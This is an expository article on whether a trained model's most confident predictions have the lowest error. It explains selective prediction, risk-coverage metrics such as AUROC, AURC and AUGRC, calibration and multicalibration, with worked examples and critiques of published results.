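# Do a Trained Model's Most Confident Predictions Have the Lowest Error?

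## What it means for confidence to rank error, and how this is measured

A trained model maps an input to a prediction, such as a photograph to the name of an animal or a set of symptoms to a diagnosis. Most models can also give each prediction a confidence score, a number that is higher for predictions that seem more likely to be correct. Users usually want the score to help them decide which predictions to act on and which to check first. It can do this only if mistakes are concentrated among the low-scoring predictions.

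In Germany's breast-cancer screening programme, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites where radiologists could switch on an AI system that tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal". The system tagged 262,055 examinations, or 57%. Doctors later confirmed 45 cancers among these, about one in 5,800, compared with about one in 70 among the remaining examinations. The count of 45 leaves out any cancer that nobody noticed at screening, and radiologists who used the system spent less time on tagged examinations (a median of 16 seconds, against 30 for those without a classification).

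Radiologists in the study read every examination, but Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged ones. The estimated cancer detection rate was 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with the 17.6% difference they observed when radiologists read everything.

That hypothetical arrangement is selective prediction. The model answers when its confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, which here sends the scan to a doctor. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies the simplest form of this rule to cervical smears, ranking the predictions by score, keeping the top share and deferring the rest.

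### Where the scores come from

The most common confidence score for a classifier is its largest softmax probability. Softmax is the final step that turns a network's raw outputs into non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the largest number belongs to the predicted class. An ensemble, such as the "deep ensembles" that Rabanser and Papernot (2025) describe in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, consists of several networks trained from different starting points, and the more their predictions disagree, the lower the confidence. A model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, can also output a variance, and a small variance means high confidence. A language model can state its confidence in words if prompted.

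These numbers don't have to be probabilities. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared several scores for the same language model and found that some stayed near zero while others exceeded 100. This doesn't harm selective prediction, because only the order of the scores matters. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as doubling every score, leaves the same predictions at the top. Selective prediction is harmed by confident errors, which are wrong predictions with scores among the highest.

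### Four different claims

"The most confident predictions have the lowest error" can mean at least four things, and people slide between them.

The claim that confidence ranks error can be a claim about averages, so that a larger share of predictions is right at a score of 0.9 than at 0.8. Huang and colleagues define this formally as rank-calibration, which requires that expected correctness never fall as confidence rises. The condition allows individual confident errors, and it also allows very weak scores. For example, suppose a score has only two levels, each covering half the predictions, and 62% are right at the high level and 60% at the low one. This score meets the condition but is almost useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

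Saying that confidence ranks error can mean that a randomly drawn correct prediction usually has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. For the two-level score above, this happens 51% of the time, counting each tie as half, which is barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

The claim that confidence ranks error can be only about the top of the ranking, meaning that the most confident 1% or 10% of predictions have a lower error rate than any wider selection would. Someone who acts only on those predictions needs little more than this, because the middle of the ranking doesn't affect them.

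Finally, it can be a claim about every group of inputs separately. Suppose a model is right on 98% of images from a clinic with a modern scanner and 70% of images from a clinic with an old one, and its confidence score depends only on which scanner was used. With equal numbers of images from each clinic, a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one 76% of the time, again with half credit for ties. Within either clinic, every prediction has the same score, so the figure is 50% and a doctor who works at only one of them learns nothing from the score.

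If accuracy rises with confidence at every level, the most confident predictions must have the lowest error, at least given enough data. Ranking pairs well does not guarantee this, and a ranking that holds over the whole population may not hold within groups. All four claims are also much weaker than a claim that confidence achieves the oracle order, which places every correct prediction above every wrong one. Real scores achieve this order only on very easy tasks, but several of the measures below use it as a reference point.

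### Ten predictions, ranked

At a given confidence threshold, coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the average error on those inputs. For right-or-wrong tasks, selective risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered.

Take ten predictions in order from most to least confident, with errors at ranks 3, 7, 9 and 10.

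| Rank | Prediction | Coverage down to this rank | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Confidence clearly ranks error to some extent here, since the top half contains one error and the bottom half three. But a user who tightened the threshold from the top six predictions to the top three would double the error rate, from 17% to 33%.

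AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the claim about pairs. It is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Six correct and four wrong predictions make 24 pairs. The error at rank 3 is above four correct predictions and the error at rank 7 is above one, so 19 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A tied pair usually counts as half a success, as it does in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026). In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) converted results from psychology to AUROC and found that people who rate their own answers tend to score between 0.6 and 0.75.

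An AUROC of 0.79 would look respectable in a results table, even though one of the three most confident predictions is wrong.

Three predictions with one error are too small a sample to be useful, and published curves use far more data. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew one from 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The network was wrong on about 29% of images when it answered every time and on about 6% when it answered only for the more confident half. The left end of a risk-coverage curve, which matters most to a cautious user, is always the least certain part because it is based on the fewest predictions. Even with 10,000 images, the most confident 1% is only 100 predictions, so two or three errors more or less would change the error rate there by two or three percentage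 points.

AUROC also requires every answer to be marked right or wrong, but free-text answers can be partly right. Huang and colleagues scored GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to trivia questions by their overlap with reference answers, and then had to choose a cut-off above which an answer counted as correct. Judged by AUROC, the probability that the model gave to its own answer did worse than other confidence scores when the cut-off was below 0.2, but did best when it was above 0.8. The task doesn't determine the cut-off, so a ranking of confidence scores by AUROC may depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

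### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Geifman and colleagues proposed summarising the curve by the area under it (AURC). For n predictions, this is the average of the n selective risks, which is 0.222 in the example (the average of the last column). A lower AURC is better. A random order would give 0.4 on average, because its expected risk at every coverage equals the overall error rate.

If a model makes any mistakes, its AURC is above zero even when confidence ranks them all last, because full coverage includes them. With the four errors at ranks 7 to 10, the area would be 0.113. Geifman and colleagues subtract this oracle value from the actual AURC and call the difference excess AURC, which is 0.109 here. For a large test set with overall error rate r, the oracle area is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

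The subtraction only partly allows the fair comparison across problems that they hoped for. Galil and colleagues give a counterexample with two models that each attach the same score to every prediction. One is right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Their excess AURC values are 0.318 and 0.178, so the more accurate model appears to rank better, although neither can rank anything. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses a rescaled version that removes this fault. It divides the excess by the difference in AURC between a random order and the oracle, so that a random order scores 1 and a perfect one scores 0 at any accuracy. The ten predictions score 0.38.

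How much a single error adds to AURC depends heavily on its rank. A mistake at rank 3 raises the selective risk at rank 3 and at every rank below it, and the increase is largest at rank 3, where the risk is averaged over the fewest predictions. In the example, that error contributes 0.143 of the total 0.222, close to two thirds, while the error at rank 10 contributes 0.01. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) worked out the general rule for large samples in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. AURC is the ordinary error rate with each error multiplied by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with a lower or equal score. The weight is 0.7 for an error in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, and it averages to 1 over all predictions.

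Papers compute AURC in different ways, so comparing their figures takes some care. The Pap smear study integrates from the first prediction to full coverage and divides by the width of that range, which it notes gives slightly larger values than integrating from zero. It also notes that pooling the predictions of five separately trained models into one curve can give a quite different area from averaging five curves, because the models' scores do not share a scale.

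### Calibration is a different property

Calibration concerns whether confidence values match accuracy, rather than how they rank predictions. If a model is calibrated, 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Galil and colleagues use 15 bins. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening for retinal disease, uses 10 and reports AUROC and AURC alongside ECE, which is good practice because a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

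Galil and colleagues describe two imaginary models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% | A |
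| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.4 | A |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.049 | 0 | B |

(The paper prints 0.12 for B's AURC. The oracle formula above gives 0.23, and A comes out ahead with either figure.)

A is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank its predictions, because it gives them all a confidence of 0.95. Any threshold keeps all of them or none, and each has the same 5% risk of being wrong. An investor using B can skip every stock with a score of 0.4 and never lose. A is the better model when the user cannot abstain. Galil and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who has to state a probability every day, for whom B's ranking is of little help and A's calibrated 0.95 is more useful.

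B's fault can be fixed by relabelling its scores, but A's can't. Changing B's 0.6 to 1 and its 0.4 to 0 makes B calibrated and keeps its ranking. Relabelling can't make A rank its predictions, because A gives them all the same score and any function of a constant is constant. Perfect calibration does force accuracy to rise with confidence, but A has only one confidence level, so it meets this condition without ranking anything.

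Both patterns occur in real data. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) plotted an AI model's confidence separately for its right and wrong answers and found datasets where the two distributions overlap heavily, so confidence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) found the opposite case, a useful ranking with poorly calibrated values, in 23,391 candidate answers from groups of AI agents deliberating on problems. Mean stated confidence was 0.790 and accuracy was 0.518, with an ECE of 0.278, but AUROC was still 0.721. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from stated confidence to observed accuracy, corrected much of the miscalibration. Answers with a corrected confidence of 0.7 or more made up 14% of the total and were right 91% of the time. The correction changes the confidence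 values but cannot rank a correct answer above a wrong one that had higher stated confidence.

ECE makes no sense for scores that were never meant as probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason. One of its scores is the model's stated confidence, which is often badly scaled. The other is the agreement among several answers to the same question, which can take only a few values when there are few answers.

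Some older measures combine calibration and separation. The Brier score, for example, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Better calibration and better separation both improve the score, so a change in it could come from either or both.

### AUGRC, and why the measures disagree

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to the steep weighting inside AURC. They propose replacing selective risk with what they call generalised risk, the number of accepted errors divided by all predictions, including those on which the model abstained. For the top three of the ten predictions, selective risk is one in three and generalised risk is one in ten. The area under the new curve is AUGRC, and it has a convenient form:

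AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

AUGRC is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or exactly one is wrong and it has the higher score. It ranges from 0 to ½, and lower is better. Each step an error moves up the ranking increases AUGRC by the same amount. For the ten predictions, AUGRC is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, where 0.05 reflects only faults in the ranking and 0.08 reflects only the model's accuracy. Excess AURC was meant to separate these two effects but does not fully do so.

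The formula also implies that when two confidence scores rank the same set of predictions, the one with the better AUROC always has the better AUGRC, because accuracy is fixed. AURC can favor the other score. If the four errors in the example moved to ranks 5, 6, 8 and 9, AUROC would drop from 0.79 to 0.75, with 18 of the 24 pairs in order, and AUGRC would worsen from 0.13 to 0.14. AURC would improve from 0.222 to 0.204, because the top four predictions would all be correct. A user who acts on only the top three or four predictions would do better with this new ranking, but one who acts on the top six would do worse, since two of those would be wrong instead of one.

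The metrics conflict more often when comparing two different classifiers, because accuracy now varies too. AUROC does not account for accuracy, while AUGRC gives it so much weight that model A scores 0.025, better than model B's 0.18, even though model A's confidence cannot rank errors at all.

Traub and colleagues regard AURC's behaviour as a defect. They compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and on five of them, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small images, AURC favoured the method with both lower accuracy and poorer ranking. The better method had made 446 errors, and four very confident ones were mainly responsible for its worse AURC. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring labelling mistakes.

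In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) chose excess AURC because of this same weighting. In their setting, a detector sorts Android apps and sends doubtful ones to an analyst. A confident error never reaches the analyst, however strict the threshold, and two detectors with equal AUROC can differ in how many such errors they make. However, excess AURC and AUGRC ordered their methods very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the choice changed less in practice than the argument might suggest.

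Whether AURC or AUGRC is the better measure depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the most confident predictions have the lowest error, AUGRC gives less weight to the errors that would refute it, while AURC captures them along with a good deal of label noise. For a user who already knows how many predictions they will act on, the right measure is the selective risk at that coverage, because both areas average over thresholds the user will never set. Traub and colleagues accept this for particular applications and recommend AUGRC for comparing methods in general. The retinal study reports two measures tied to a specific operating point, the error rate at 90% coverage and the largest coverage that keeps the error rate at 5%.

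Such figures also show a limit that AUROC does not. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested language models on diagnosing rare diseases. Qwen-32B separated its right and wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but only about 4.3% of its answers were right. Even if all the right answers were among its most confident 10%, only about 43% of that group would be right. Getting higher accuracy from the same predictions would require accepting fewer of them.

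In their usual form, all of these measures also count every error equally. In mammography, a missed cancer and a needless recall each count as one error, although the missed cancer is more serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical selective risk at every coverage, and so identical AURC and excess AURC, while one makes the more serious mistakes among its most confident predictions and the other makes the less serious ones there. It also constructs pairs in which one system is strictly better by AURC and the other is strictly better by a measure that accounts for the severity of errors.

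## When the order must hold, and what limits it

These measures all apply to an order a model has already produced. We can also work out which order would be best and when ranking by a model's confidence must come close to it.

The best order follows from a rule that C.-K. Chow developed in a 1957 paper on machines that read characters and a 1970 paper that set a fixed penalty for abstaining. Under this rule, a model should answer when its expected loss on an input is below the penalty and abstain when it is above. If every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss is one minus the correctness probability, which is the true probability that the model's prediction is right, given the input. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the model should answer wherever its correctness probability is above 0.8.

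Most users have a target share of cases for the model to handle or a maximum error rate, rather than a penalty for abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same order is optimal for all three kinds of user, and only the threshold differs.

Ranking predictions by their probability of being correct gives a single order that has the lowest selective risk at every coverage. Suppose a user accepts 100 predictions that each have a 70% chance of being right and rejects 100 that each have a 90% chance. Swapping them keeps coverage the same and removes 20 expected errors. The user can keep making such swaps until none helps, and then every accepted prediction is at least as likely to be correct as every rejected one. The same argument works at any coverage. If predictions tie at the threshold, it doesn't matter which of them the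 user accepts.

The exchange argument works for any fixed set of predictions, so the result holds for bad models as well as good ones. It also extends to errors that differ in severity. If a needless recall counts as a loss of 1 and a missed cancer as a loss of 50, a "no cancer" prediction with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 1, while a "recall" prediction with a 30% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 0.3. Chow's rule therefore accepts the recall first, although it is much more likely to be wrong. When the model predicts a quantity, the ideal score is the expected squared error, which the predicted variance is meant to approximate.

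*Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses likelihood ratios to find the optimal selection, which leads to the same order. The ratio divides how common an input is among the model's right predictions by how common it is among its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the odds that the prediction is right times a constant, so it increases with the probability that the prediction is right.

Franc and colleagues call any score that puts inputs in this order, whatever its scale, a "proper uncertainty score". Nobody knows the correctness probabilities of a real model. A trained model only provides estimates of them, so the useful question is how much of the order remains when those estimates are imperfect.

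### From calibration to order

A calibrated score guarantees part of the order. Raising its threshold never lowers selective accuracy, and increases it whenever some predictions drop out and some remain. When the threshold rises from *t* to *u*, the predictions that drop out have confidence below *u*, so, by calibration, less than a share *u* of them are right. The predictions that remain have confidence of at least *u*, so at least a share *u* of them are right. The original selection combined both groups, so its accuracy was lower than that of the predictions that remain.

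The proof requires only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it also holds for a model that is overconfident by ten percentage points at every level. Small calibration errors can reverse the order only between nearby confidence levels. If accuracy at every level is within 0.02 of the stated confidence, then for any two levels more than 0.04 apart, the higher one must have higher accuracy.

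A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's most confident predictions have the lowest error, because ECE is an average over all predictions. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated except on its most confident 1% of predictions, where it states 0.99 and is right half the time. That adds only 0.0049 to its ECE (1% of 0.49). The model would count as extremely well calibrated by the usual standards, even though its most confident predictions are among its least accurate.

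A strictly increasing recalibration can't fix this reversal, because it keeps the predictions in the same order and so leaves the risk-coverage curve, AUROC, AURC and AUGRC unchanged. In the example above, it couldn't even make the model calibrated, because it would have to lower the 0.99 to 0.5 while keeping it above all the lower scores. Isotonic regression, which allows flat steps, would handle the reversal by giving the top predictions and many of those below them the same value. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax step, can change the order a little when there are three or more classes.

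More flexible corrections can reorder predictions, but not necessarily for the better. To improve the ranking, Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), recommends vector scaling, which applies a learned linear transformation to the raw outputs, and a form of binning. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, the version of the same work that Rabanser published with Nicolas Papernot, advises against both, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lowered AUROC. Binning does damage because it gives every prediction in a bin the same score, which erases the order inside the bin.

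### Reversals that the curve can hide

When calibration fails, a stricter threshold may or may not help. Write A(c) for the selective accuracy at coverage c, and a(c) for the accuracy of the predictions exactly at the threshold. A(c) is the average of a over everything from the top of the ranking down to c, and differentiating that average gives

A′(c) = (a(c) − A(c)) / c

A slight increase in the threshold improves selective accuracy exactly when the predictions at the threshold are less accurate than the average of those above it. In the earlier example of ten predictions, the error rate was higher for the top three than for the top six because the three predictions that dropped out were all correct.

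The condition compares the threshold with an average, not with the predictions just above it, so part of the ranking can be reversed without showing on the curve. The figures below are invented, and each tenth contains the same number of predictions.

| Predictions, from most confident | Accuracy within this tenth | Selective accuracy down to here |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 98% | 98.0% |
| Second tenth | 96% | 97.0% |
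| Third tenth | 80% | 91.3% |
| Fourth tenth | 90% | 91.0% |
| Fifth tenth | 70% | 86.8% |

Selective accuracy falls at every step, as it would with a perfect order, even though the fourth tenth of the ranking is clearly more accurate than the third. A user who wants 30% coverage gets 91.3% accuracy, but would get 94.7% if the fourth tenth replaced the third. The reversal is visible only when accuracy is plotted within separate slices of the ranking.

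A reversal at the very top, however, would show up in the curve. If the top tenth were right 90% of the time and the second tenth 96%, selective accuracy would rise from 90% to 93% as coverage grew from 10% to 20%, instead of falling. A smoothly falling curve is therefore decent evidence that the order holds among the most confident predictions, provided there are enough of them to measure, and weaker evidence that it holds in the middle.

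### Confident errors under a correct average order

Even if accuracy rises with confidence at every level, some of the most confident predictions can be wrong, and the score is often not the cause. If photographs are so blurred that careful annotators split 95 to 5 over what each one shows, a model that predicts the majority label will disagree with the recorded label one time in twenty. No ranking of these photographs can lower that error rate, because nothing in the images indicates which label an annotator chose.

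For the model, missing information has the same effect. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that screens X-rays for a disease at a hospital that also has the patients' medical histories. Two patients with nearly identical X-rays get the same prediction with the same confidence, and for one of them the prediction may be wrong. From the X-rays alone, the error looks like chance, but a doctor with both histories might have predicted it. The correctness probability in Chow's rule always depends on the information available, so someone who knows more can rank the same predictions better.

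The score itself is at fault when it gives the same confidence to inputs that the model could have told apart. Suppose that half of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 come from easy inputs, where the model is right 99% of the time, and half from hard inputs, where it is right 81% of the time. Suppose also that each prediction with a confidence of 0.85 has an 85% chance of being right. The score is calibrated, and accuracy rises from 85% to 90% between the two levels, as the proof requires. But the score ranks the hard inputs, at 81%, above the inputs at 85%, which reverses their order under Chow's rule.

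### Calibration within many groups, and predicting one's own loss

Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that rules out this kind of averaging. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a fairness condition. In the version Gollakota and colleagues use, a model gives a probability p that a yes-or-no outcome y, coded as 1 or 0, will be yes. The average of w × (y − p) must be close to zero for every weight function w in a chosen collection, where each w takes values between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest absolute value of these averages.

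The collection determines how demanding this requirement is. If the weights may depend only on p, the requirement is ordinary calibration. A weight that equals 1 for hard inputs with a stated probability of 0.9, and 0 elsewhere, would reveal the problem in the example, since the average of y − p on those inputs is −0.09. If the collection contained every function of the input, p would have to equal the true probability everywhere, and ranking by confidence would follow Chow's rule exactly. Real collections fall between these extremes, so predictions may still be badly calibrated for a group the collection omits.

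A more practical way to look for violations is to train a second model to predict the loss of the first. Any predicted probability p implies an estimate of the loss. For squared loss, (y − p)², the estimate is p(1 − p), or 0.09 when p is 0.9. Gollakota and colleagues ask whether a second model, given the input as well as p, can predict the actual loss more accurately than p(1 − p) does. They call the improvement, measured in squared error, the loss predictor's advantage.

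They prove that the best available advantage and the multicalibration error rise and fall together. Half the advantage is at most the multicalibration error, and the multicalibration error is at most the square root of the best advantage in a slightly larger class of loss predictors. The weights come from the places where the loss predictor disagrees with p(1 − p). For squared loss, the reason is visible in one line of algebra:

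(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The difference between the actual loss and the loss implied by the model's prediction p is the calibration error, y − p, times a factor that depends only on p. Anything that helps predict this difference must therefore be related to a calibration error. The factor is zero at p = 0.5, where the loss is 0.25 for either outcome, so the method can't detect calibration errors there. For confident predictions the factor is close to 1 or −1, which is useful when the top of the ranking matters most.

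Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two tabular datasets, about credit default and bank marketing, with 13 and 15 groups respectively, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. They trained six kinds of model and four kinds of loss predictor. The worse a model's calibration in its worst group, the more the loss predictors improved on the model's own estimate of its loss. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, the gains were larger in the groups with worse calibration. Logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks were well calibrated overall, and the loss predictors barely improved on their estimates, even within individual groups.

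A loss predictor can also use information the original model didn't have, such as the patients' histories in the X-ray example. It may then predict the loss well even if the original model made good use of everything in the image.

### The distance to the oracle order

Chow's order differs from the oracle order, because achieving the oracle order generally requires knowing the outcomes. If a model's overall accuracy is a, the oracle's selective accuracy is 100% up to coverage a, and a/c at any larger coverage c. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between the oracle's selective accuracy and the model's the selective classification gap. Its average over all coverages is the excess AURC.

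The gap splits exactly into two parts:

gap = (oracle accuracy − best attainable accuracy) + (best attainable accuracy − actual accuracy)

Here the best attainable accuracy is the accuracy the same predictions would have at the same coverage if they were ranked by their probability of being correct. The difference between oracle and attainable accuracy comes from errors that can't be identified from the input, so no score computed from the input can remove it. The difference between attainable and actual accuracy is the ranking loss.

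Two models that are both right 80% of the time can differ greatly in how much of their gap is ranking loss. Suppose one has an 80% chance of being right on every input. At 50% coverage its gap is 20 percentage points, but its ranking loss is zero because every prediction is equally likely to be right. The other model is always right on 80% of inputs and always wrong on the rest. Its best attainable order is the oracle order, so any gap is ranking loss. A large gap therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence is badly ordered.

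Rabanser and Papernot break the gap down further, and present it as an upper bound with five terms:

- The noise term is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs.
- An approximation term is meant to capture how far the model falls short of that classifier.
- The ranking term is the ranking loss defined above.
- A statistical term covers chance variation in a finite test set.
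- A remainder covers imperfect training and changes in the data.

The approximation term, as printed, doesn't measure what it is supposed to. For a task with two classes, 0 and 1, it is the average difference between the probability that the model is right and the probability that the true class is 1. When the model predicts class 1, these probabilities are equal, so the term is zero however bad the prediction is. When the model predicts class 0, the term is usually positive, even if class 0 is the best possible answer.

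If the true class is 1 for a random 10% of inputs, and the class can't be predicted from the input, always predicting 0 is optimal. The table applies the printed formula to that rule and to always predicting 1, at 10% coverage and with unlimited data.

| | Always predict 0 | Always predict 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Noise term | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Printed approximation term | 0.8 | 0 |
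| Ranking term | 0 | 0 |
| Printed upper bound on the gap | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Actual gap | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For the terrible rule the actual gap is nine times the supposed upper bound, so the theorem is false as stated. To fix it, the approximation term should be the best classifier's chance of being right minus the model's own chance, and both this term and the noise term should be averaged over the inputs with the highest correctness probabilities. The noise, approximation and ranking terms then add up to exactly the gap at any coverage up to the model's overall accuracy, and to at least the gap at higher coverage. In the example they give the correct values, 0.1 and 0.9.

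The statistical term also needs care at low coverage, because in the paper it shrinks as the whole test set grows, not as more predictions are accepted.

### What the experiments found

None of this affects the measurements in the paper, because Rabanser and Papernot never compute the approximation term. They change one factor at a time and measure how the total gap changes. Their results support the view that the gap has several separate causes, though they don't show exactly how much each contributes.

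Their simplest test uses "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. Making the crescents overlap lowered selective accuracy. Replacing a small neural network with logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary between the crescents, widened the gap. On photographs, the accuracy-coverage curve was lower for images on which human labellers disagreed more.

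The CIFAR-100 experiments used three networks and compared four ways of getting a confidence score: the largest softmax probability; the same probability after temperature scaling; self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples while the network learns; and an ensemble of five networks. Each cell in the table below, from Rabanser, shows the area of the gap followed by the ECE. Lower is better for both.

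| Confidence score | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

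Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but barely changed its gap, which is the clearest evidence in the paper that calibration and order are separate problems. The ensemble had the smallest gap every time, but switching from the small network to ResNet-18 reduced the gap far more than any change of score.

Rabanser and Papernot credit the ensemble's advantage to better ranking. The table can't establish this because an ensemble also changes the predictions, usually for the better, and the area of the gap depends on accuracy as well as ranking. The two acknowledge that the causes interact and that self-adaptive training affects both accuracy and ranking.

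A smaller set of tests on Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, used the softmax probability of the first token of a multiple-choice answer as the confidence score. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the 12-billion-parameter model was right 74.5% of the time and had a gap area of 0.082. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 59.6% of the time and had a gap area of 0.107. On ARC-Challenge, another question set, the gap area was 0.091 for the larger model and 0.114 for the smaller.

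The smaller model's gap on MMLU was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 for the "noisiest" quarter. The paper attributes the difference to noise in the questions, but the questions were sorted by how well people and language models agreed on them. A clear question that language models tend to get wrong would also fall in the noisiest quarter, so difficulty probably explains some of the difference.

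They also trained small networks to predict the errors of image classifiers, following Gollakota and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of these loss predictors grew little during training, whichever score they were compared with. On CIFAR-100, it grew a lot against the plain and temperature-scaled softmax probabilities, but very little against self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car, it grew little only against the ensemble. The paper reports each advantage as a change since the first pass through the training data, so a value near zero doesn't mean the loss predictor had no advantage.

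Rabanser and Papernot also claim that the ranking loss at any coverage is at most √(2 × Adv), where Adv is the best loss predictor's advantage. This bound can fail at low coverage, where a cautious user would want it to hold. Suppose a model has confidence 1 on 1% of inputs and is always wrong on them. On all other inputs, its confidence is 0.9 and it is right 90% of the time. A perfect loss predictor has an advantage of 0.01, which would limit the ranking loss to 0.14. At 1% coverage, the actual ranking loss is 0.9, because the model gets every accepted input wrong and a better order would have got 90% right.

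The proof omits a division by the coverage c. A bound of √(2 × Adv / c) holds if Adv is the advantage of the best possible loss predictor. Selecting by confidence and selecting by correctness probability can differ on at most a share 2c of all inputs, and the mismatch between confidence and correctness probability on those inputs limits how much error selecting by confidence can add. At 1% coverage, this bound is ten times as large as the printed one, so a loss predictor's small average advantage is weak evidence about the most confident 1% of predictions.

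A large advantage also doesn't prove that the order is bad, as the paper suggests. If a model's confidence is always 0.3 above its true chance of being right, a loss predictor gains an advantage of 0.09 just by correcting the scale, even though the order is already perfect. A more informative test would correct the scale first and then check whether the loss predictor still has an advantage.

The last experiments used test data that differed from the training data. Shearing, rotating or shifting the two moons widened the gap. CIFAR-10C adds blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 images. The gap area rose from 0.004 on clean images to about 0.015 at the mildest level of corruption and 0.106 at the strongest. The gap also widened on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset, when the test images came from a hospital outside the training data.

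Rabanser and Papernot conclude that classifiers under such shifts become confidently wrong. They may well be right, but excess AURC alone doesn't show it, because it can grow as accuracy falls even if the ranking gets no worse, as in Galil and colleagues' example of two models with constant scores. To distinguish a worse ranking from a higher error rate, we would need AUROC, or accuracy within slices of the ranking, on the shifted data.

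## Image and text classifiers on familiar data: how well confidence ranks, and which training choices spoil it

When test data come from the same source as the training data, confidence usually ranks a classifier's predictions quite well. The exceptions include some very accurate models, and researchers have traced many of these failures to common training methods.

In 1990 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network that read handwritten zip codes, and rejected doubtful predictions using the gap between its two largest outputs as a confidence score. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline for spotting errors in deep networks. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied this score to selective prediction in 2017. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found that it ranked predictions better than Monte Carlo dropout,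 which needs more computation because it runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

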